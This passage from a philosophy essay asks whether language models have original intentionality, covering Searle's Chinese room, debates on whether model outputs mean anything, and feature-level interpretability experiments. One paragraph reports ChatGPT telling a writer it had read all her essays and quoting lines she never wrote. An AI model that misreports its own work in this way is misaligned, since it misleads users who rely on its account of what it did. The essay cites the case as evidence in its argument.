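With equal weights, the bacterium gets (½ + ½ + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0)/7, or about 0.43. If a system needs at least 0.5 to qualify, the bacterium narrowly fails. Other weights give different results:

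| Weights | Bacterium | Infant |
|---|---|---|
| All seven criteria count equally | 0.43 (fails) | 0.86 (passes) |
| Only error, use and needs count, and they count equally | 0.83 (passes) | 1.00 (passes) |
| Experience counts for half, and the others share the rest equally | 0.25 (fails) | 0.92 (passes) |
| Norms count for 60 percent, and the others share the rest equally | 0.20 (fails) | 0.40 (fails) |

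The bacterium passes only if we adopt something like a biological theory of content, while the infant passes unless we care mostly about norms. The shopping list and the thermostat fail on all four sets of weights. The list scores zero because it has none of the features that would suggest its content is its own, but it still has content, since it is plainly about milk.

Numerical weights also don't capture the view that all original intentionality depends on experience. On that view, a system without experience lacks original intentionality however well it meets the other criteria. If one criterion can overrule all the others, the account has a single requirement with some supporting evidence, rather than a cluster of criteria.

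### Can we choose the weights fairly?

A critic may suspect that people weight the criteria to get the verdicts they already want. For example, someone who is sure that bacteria have no intentionality can give experience enough weight to exclude them.

Boyd's version of the theory partly solves this problem, because it lets us test a list of criteria empirically. If a criterion has a separate cause from the rest, we should remove it from the cluster, as Buckner recommends. If it reliably predicts the others, we have a reason to give it more weight, whether or not we think bacteria have original intentionality.

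Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that convention always plays some part in deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type and where one mechanism ends and another begins. For instance, an octopus's brain is built very differently from ours, so whether the two share a mechanism depends on how much detail we consider.

The correlations between learning, needs and perhaps experience in animals may also be a poor guide to other cases. These features go together in animals because of their shared evolutionary history, and a system with a different history could have some of them without the rest.

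### Signs and ingredients

Another objection is that the criteria may be only symptoms of original intentionality. A rash is good evidence of measles, but it isn't what makes an illness measles. Flexible learning might likewise be a sign of original intentionality without being part of it.

Signs may be enough to tell us which systems have original intentionality, but to say what it consists in, we have to separate the features that constitute it from those that only indicate it. Khalidi's point about causal structure suggests that the features in a cluster can be ordered in this way. One test is to imagine that a state lacks a feature and ask whether it could still have content. A beaver's tail slap could be a false alarm even if the beaver were incapable of flexible learning, so flexible learning is probably only a sign. But it is hard to see what content a state could have if nothing could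 count as its being false, inaccurate or unsatisfied, so the possibility of error looks like part of what original intentionality consists in.

Needs may also be an ingredient, since they help explain why some errors are the creature's own and not just failures to do what somebody else wanted. The test works less well for experience and norms. Horgan and Tienson would say that we can't take away all experience and leave original content behind, and Millikan would say that we can, but each would be relying on the theory the test was supposed to check.

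### Cases without an answer

A cluster of criteria will also leave some cases undecided. The bacterium's score of 0.43 is close to the cutoff, and the cutoff is arbitrary, so there may be no fact about whether the bacterium has original intentionality.

This is a problem only if we expect a sharp boundary. Chemists don't give up the category of metals because some elements are hard to classify, and even Searle allowed that we may not know what to say about fleas. The regress argument doesn't require a sharp boundary either, because it requires only that content have a source somewhere, and one clear case is enough. For unclear cases, it seems sensible to follow Akagi's advice and say which criteria a system meets and why people disagree about the rest.

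But this reply may not work if original intentionality depends on experience. Many philosophers think a creature either has some experience, however faint, or has none at all. If both claims are true, the bacterium's case has a definite answer, even if we never find out what it is.

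## Do language models have original intentionality?

The debate about whether a computer could think about anything goes back to John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass him questions in Chinese through a slot. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules for producing other shapes, and passes the results back. The people outside think a native speaker wrote the answers, but the man doesn't know what the questions are about. He does what a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

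Some critics replied that the man is only one part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and room understands Chinese. Others, in what Searle called the robot reply, thought the room lacked contact with the things its symbols stand for, and suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle answered by putting the man in the robot. Some of the symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. Searle added that proponents of the robot reply concede his main point, since they require causal connections with the world as well as a program.

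Searle is right about the concession, but the man's ignorance doesn't show that the *robot* has no states about rice. On teleosemantic theories, some cells in a toad's brain represent worms, even though no cell understands anything about them. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) notes that Searle asked what it takes to understand symbols, while Stevan Harnad, who described the "symbol grounding problem" in 1990, asked what it takes for symbols to mean anything. A system's symbols might mean something even if the system doesn't understand them.

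A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets its behavior from training rather than from rules written by engineers. Engineers start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and have it predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast collection of human writing. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Further training rewards answers that people prefer or that pass some test. To produce a reply, the finished model computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats.

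We can ask three questions about such a model:

- Do the words it outputs mean anything?
- Do its internal states have content?
- If so, is that content its own?

Marta's shopping list has meaningful words but no internal states with content, and its meaning is derived. So a language model could output any number of true sentences without having original intentionality.

### Do a model's words mean anything?

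Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a simple argument that they do not:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions.
2. Language models do not have these intentions.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

Their main support for the first premise comes from ambiguity. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes that a flying mammal is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Most people would still judge that what she said is false, so her intention seems to settle which kind of bat she was talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, since any sound could have meant something else in another language. The intention need not be conscious. Sita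 only needs to have a concept of the mammal, and that concept must have led her to speak.

To support the second premise, they point out that a model starts with the same list of numbers for "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about. They add that engineers can train the same type of network on proteins or brain scans, and that nothing in the network marks its data as language. They say that if a model has any beliefs, these are only about which tokens tend to occur together.

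Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about "bat" shows less than they suppose. A model starts with the same numbers for both kinds of bat, but then changes them according to the surrounding words. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) uses the example of "racket". Training pushes the model's representation one way when the word occurs near "tennis" and "serve", and another way when it occurs near "din" and "banging". Sita also hears the same sound for both kinds of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that the resulting state is a *concept* of anything, but they would need a theory of internal content to show it.

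Stone and Stojnić reject the first premise. Suppose someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "rats". The sentence is false, not meaningless, although the speaker never intended to use the word "rats". They conclude that the word someone produces depends on which item was selected from the speaker's mental dictionary, and on that item's history among earlier speakers. Convention then gives the word its meaning. Sita selected the word for the mammal, so this account explains her case too, and her case doesn't show that the word depends on her intentions. On their view, language models select words by a process similar enough to the human one for their outputs to be English.

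Pronouns seem harder, because convention doesn't assign "she" to anyone in particular. Stone and Stojnić think that the structure of a conversation does more to determine what pronouns refer to than people realize. When people hear "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", they take it as a mistake about Reagan's sex, even though they could easily suppose that the speaker meant Thatcher. If the speaker's intentions determined whom "her" refers to, the sentence should sound fine. This is good evidence about that sentence, but it's less clear what rule of grammar could determine what "that" and "there" refer to when someone unpacking boxes says "That goes back there."

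They also argue that we can't say what is wrong with chatbots' outputs unless those outputs have meaning. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. Its replies said it had read every word, and they quoted lines she had never written. We can't call these statements false if they don't mean anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that a model's false sentences are false only on an "ersatz" meaning, which we give them by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. We could do the same with an ant's trail that happened to spell out a sentence. But a model outputs English words because of how people have used them, and the ant's trail has no such connection with English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because it preserves what Rachel Carson meant. They deny that a model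 preserves meaning in this way. If a community used English words in the same patterns as we do but with different meanings, a model trained on its writing would have the same weights as one trained on ours. That may be true, but a photocopier would also make the same marks whatever Carson had meant by hers. A better reason for doubt is that models produce new sentences, so we need to know how these could get a meaning.

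Grindrod proposes two answers. The first draws on Gareth Evans, who distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who can add to it because they have dealings with the person named, from its consumers, who only draw on what others have contributed. We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle", but we still refer to him. Models could likewise use names meaningfully even if they are consumers of every name. (Evans also required a speaker to intend to join the practice, a condition that Grindrod drops.) The second answer draws on Millikan, who holds that a word has its function because of what it has done for earlier speakers and hearers. A word produced without any accompanying thought keeps this function as long as its history helps explain why it was produced.

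Designers' intentions may also give a model's words meaning. Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an e-mail account. Each automatic message from their bank refers to one of them, though nobody at the bank had either in mind. Wheeler thinks ChatGPT's names refer in a similar way, because its designers intended it to produce true answers and succeeded. On this view, an identical program that came together by accident, like Swampman, would say nothing true. Steffen Koch had argued that models inherit reference from the people whose writing they learn from, as speakers do on Kripke's account. Wheeler objects that training uses this writing only as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy.

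The bank's programmers linked the name in a message to a customer's record, but nobody did the same for "Texas" and Texas. Stone and Stojnić make a similar objection to any appeal to designers. The link has to come from the writing that the model learned from, and Wheeler accepts that this writing is also necessary. Koch therefore seems closer to the truth than Wheeler allows, even if a model doesn't inherit names exactly as a person does.

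Model outputs are therefore probably meaningful, but largely because of how people have used the words. This doesn't completely distinguish models from people, since a pupil's use of "Napoleon" also depends on other people. Any difference must be in what the pupil and the model themselves contribute.

### What do a model's internal states represent?

Researchers often look for content in a model by training a second, smaller program to detect some property from the model's internal states. Grindrod cites a 2019 study in which Ian Tenney and colleagues found that the states of BERT, an early language model, carry information about parts of speech and about which expressions refer to the same thing. But a state can carry information that the system never uses, as a tree's rings carry information about its age. Researchers can learn more by changing the state and observing what the model does.

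Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it supplied "Austin". Their experiment went roughly like this:

1. They analyzed the model's activity into *features*, which are patterns that tend to occur when a text concerns a particular subject.
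2. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, although the sentence did not mention Texas. Together with features for capitals, these made "Austin" more probable.
3. They suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California in their place.
4. The model then output "Sacramento".

At least part of the process went through an intermediate representation of Texas, which the rest of the model used to find the capital. So the model was not just associating "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin".

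Whether this is real content depends on one's theory of representation. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein surveyed the main theories and argued that language models meet key conditions of all of them. They were less sure that models' dispositions to act are stable enough to count as beliefs and desires. The Texas feature illustrates what the theories require and where they leave room for doubt.

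| What gives a state content | Why the Texas feature might qualify | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Information | It occurs when a text concerns Texas | It may carry information only about words |
| Causal dependence | Stray causes may activate it only because texts about Texas do | Texas affects it only through what people have written or recorded |
| Matching structure | Features for states are related to features for capitals as states are to capitals | Other things could have the same structure |
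| Function | Training kept it because it improved the model's predictions | Its function may be to match texts, not the world |
| Experience | It could qualify if it gave rise to an experience as of Texas | We don't know whether the model has experiences |
| Social norms | It could qualify if the model takes part in making and defending claims | Producing sentences may not be enough for taking part |

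Several of these doubts are versions of the distality problem, which came up earlier when we asked whether Marta's state is about a horse or a pattern on her retinas. According to Grindrod, Dario Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply that our own connection with Aristotle also depends entirely on other people's words. That is a fair reply about Aristotle, but unlike a model trained only on text, we have seen other people. Many current models also take in images. If the same feature responded to the word "Texas", a map of the state and a photograph of the Alamo, it would be harder to argue that the feature was only about a word.

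Some critics would say that none of this matters, because a model just multiplies arrays of numbers, or just predicts the next token. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply in *Deflating Deflationism* that such an explanation rules out a mental one only if the two compete and the mindless one is better. We don't usually think an account of someone's neurons shows that the person has no beliefs. In Lindsey's experiment, the arithmetic explains every step, but the researchers could predict which change would produce "Sacramento" because they had identified features for Texas and California.

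Mistakes are not decisive evidence against content either. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because he is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle had been changed so that the mother was already dead. Many people likewise say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that it was Noah. A familiar pattern can override what a person or model could otherwise work out. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we may sometimes credit models with knowledge, beliefs and desires, if having these doesn't require much, but should be more careful about consciousness.

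### Is the content the model's own?

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that models have only derived intentionality. Keshet's main concern is moral responsibility, which requires being able to commit oneself to something. Commitment requires states that mean something to the one who has them. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is malfunctioning, but it isn't mistaken, because the reading means nothing to it. A model may likewise produce an argument for keeping promises and later an argument for breaking them, without treating either as binding. The random element in how a model selects tokens doesn't amount to making a choice either.

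Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but this tells us little about content. Engineers can remove the randomness by always selecting the most probable token, and the Texas feature would still work the same way. A bigger problem is that the feature seems to fit neither of Keshet's definitions. Keshet defines derived intentionality as what outsiders attribute to a system, and intrinsic intentionality as what has meaning for the system itself. The Texas feature helped produce "Austin" before anyone had found it, so its role doesn't depend on interpretation. But we have no good reason yet to think that Texas means anything *to* the model.

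Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, goes to the other extreme and rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality for brains and machines alike. Choi starts with Searle's rulebook. It can't just list questions with their answers, because Chinese has infinitely many questions about arithmetic and the book has finitely many pages. It must contain general methods. To measure how general a system is, Choi defines its intelligence density:

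*I* = log *N* / *C*

Here *N* is the number of independent outputs the system can produce, and *C* is the length of its full description. For a table of stored answers, *C* grows with every answer, so *I* shrinks toward zero as the table gets bigger. A short multiplication program can handle longer and longer numbers without getting longer itself, so *I* grows without limit. Choi says the program *knows* multiplication, while the table has only memorized it. On this account, intentionality is simply the existence of a finite mechanism that produces correct and independent outputs over a whole domain.

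This is a useful way to distinguish a method from a list, and it shows that Searle's rulebook is more impressive than it sounds. But it doesn't eliminate the difference between original and derived intentionality, because that distinction concerns where content comes from, and Choi explicitly leaves aside how a mechanism came to exist. Choi also says that an output is correct only relative to a specified domain, since one plus one is two in ordinary arithmetic and zero in some other systems. If someone outside the machine has to specify the domain, that person's thoughts may be the source of the machine's content. If nobody has to, we need to know what makes the machine a device for plus and not for quus.

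Keshet and Choi therefore both leave out the most important question here, which is whether anything in a model's own history or activity could determine what its states are about, as selection and learning may do for animals.

### Is training a source of function?

Training resembles natural selection in that it keeps states because of their effects. A model has the Texas feature because states like it led to better predictions, and weight adjustments during training preserved them. Training involves no population of competing models that reproduce, but most defenders of teleosemantics don't require one, since they allow that an individual's learning can create functions too.

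The feature doesn't get its content from engineers' thoughts about Texas. The engineers chose a training goal and a collection of text, but they didn't plan the feature and may not have thought about Texas at all. The survival robot's state about an unforeseen fuel was similar.

It is less clear that the function concerns the world. Suppose that most people who write about Australia's capital wrongly call it Sydney. A model trained only to predict their writing performs its function if it makes "Sydney" the most probable answer, even though that answer is false. In a 2021 paper that Grindrod discusses, Patrick Butlin doubted for this sort of reason that prediction gives a model's outputs meaning. Grindrod adds that a model could learn to predict an invented language whose words referred to nothing, so success at prediction doesn't guarantee content about the world. A model trained on real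 writing may still have such content, since its features may help it predict only because they match how things are.

If people reward a model in later training for giving the true answer, "Sydney" becomes a failure. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training on human judgments can in this way give a model functions that involve the world. Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively minor stage of training could determine whether a model has intentionality, when models were already impressive before that stage. But how impressive a system is doesn't determine what its states are for, and a short lesson can give a person's mental state a new function. Grindrod's description of this training as minor is also out of date, since developers now rely heavily on training in which a model writes a program or solves a problem and gets a reward only if the result passes a test.

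These rewards make it more plausible that a model's states have functions that involve the world. They do less to make those functions the model's own, because people still choose what to reward, which raises the same difficulty as the farm gate. The content of the Texas feature would be at least partly derived on Millikan's theory, but it could be original on Dretske's if the people who choose the rewards don't determine that content.

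Dog breeding suggests that human choices need not make content derived. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce, and owners reward dogs for finding birds or herding sheep, but nobody concludes that a sheepdog's perception of a sheep is really the breeder's. However, sheepdogs descend from animals that already perceived things and acted on what they perceived, and language models have no such ancestors. The comparison therefore refutes the claim that human selection always makes content derived, but it can't establish that a model's content is original.

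### Agents with tasks but no needs

A model that only answers questions does little that resembles an animal's pursuit of food. But developers also run models as agents. Software carries out the commands a model outputs, such as opening a file or running a program, and returns the results to the model. An agent can continue like this for hours.

Suppose Marta asks an agent to repair the program that tracks the corner shop's stock. The agent runs a test, finds that the program counts each delivery of milk twice, changes a line and runs the test again. If the file is locked, it looks for another way to make the change, and it stops when the test succeeds. The agent organizes its activity around what it can do with the files and corrects it in response to the consequences, so it meets both conditions for practical directedness. We can also predict more by treating the agent as aiming at a working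 program than by listing its responses to particular inputs, which was the criterion that separated the rabbit from the bacterium.

The agent therefore seems to be directed at repairing the program, but Marta gave it this goal. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls a system an "agentic tool" if it can pursue goals with some autonomy while its goals and limits remain grounded in human design and use. Such a system can set itself smaller goals that nobody mentioned, like unlocking a file. But a dog that fetches a stick for its owner also has a goal that came from someone else, so the origin of a goal isn't enough to show that directedness is derived.

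The more important difference is that the dog has needs. It will be hungry tonight whether or not it finds the stick. The agent is not harmed if the shop's program never works, just as a thermostat is not harmed by a cold room. Training may make an agent behave as if finishing a task mattered to it, but that behavior is not evidence that failure harms it.

This might change if a company let agents earn money for the computers they run on, and an agent stopped running when its money ran out. After a few years, some agents might have states that persist because they helped to keep those agents running. On Shea's view, those states could then have functions that nobody had assigned. Thompson would want to know whether such an agent also produced and repaired itself, as living things do. Philosophers who think that needs require feelings would say that even this isn't enough for the agent to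 have needs. We can discover empirically what keeps a given agent running, but whether the agent needs it depends partly on our theory of needs.

### The criteria applied to a language model

We can apply the seven criteria from our earlier table of cases to an agent like Marta's.

| Criterion | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Error by its own standard | Unclear | Whether a standard set by training can be the model's own |
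| Sensitivity to absent things | Yes | Experiments such as the one on Texas, which the text did not mention |
| Content used by the system itself | Yes | The effects of changing internal states, if these states have content |
| Flexible learning | Yes | Its ability to learn a new task from examples |
| Needs of its own | No | How the agent keeps running, and what counts as a need |
| Experience | Unclear | What produces experience, and whether models have it |
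| Participation in norms | Partly | Whether giving reasons and accepting corrections is enough |

With equal weights and the same scoring as before, the agent gets 4.5/7, or about 0.64, which puts it between the bacterium and the infant. If only error, use and needs count, it scores 0.5, which just meets the cutoff. These numbers deserve little weight, because half a point comes from our not knowing whether models have experiences, and even a high score is weak evidence that content is original.

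Language models seem clearly capable of flexible learning, since they can pick up a new task from an example in a conversation. This usually doesn't change the model's weights, so unless the software saves what the model learned, the next conversation starts without it. That makes its learning less like an animal's, though a person who forgot everything overnight would still have learned things during the day.

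Whether a model can go wrong by its own standard is mainly a theoretical question. An agent revises its work when a test fails, and if that is enough for having a standard, it has one. If the standard must also come from the system's needs or history, the answer depends on whether training counts as such a source. More experiments on the Texas feature would show what activates it and what it does, but not which of these requirements is correct.

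An agent does some of what people do when they make claims. It can state that an error is in one file, run a test, and withdraw the claim because of the result. It may also contradict its user on the same grounds. Like the child who disagrees with her father about the dog, the agent seems to judge a claim by the thing the claim is about. Keshet would object that the agent isn't committed to any of these claims, and that its designers, its users and the institutions that deploy it remain responsible for them. For Brandom, too, a claim requires someone whom others can hold to it. We can correct the agent, but it's doubtful that we can hold it responsible for what it claimed last week, particularly if it keeps no record of the claim.

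Experience is a harder case, because we lack both an agreed theory and the relevant facts. Asking a model whether it has experiences is not much help. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that models learn from text full of people's descriptions of their own experiences, which could explain why a model produces such descriptions whether or not it has any experiences.
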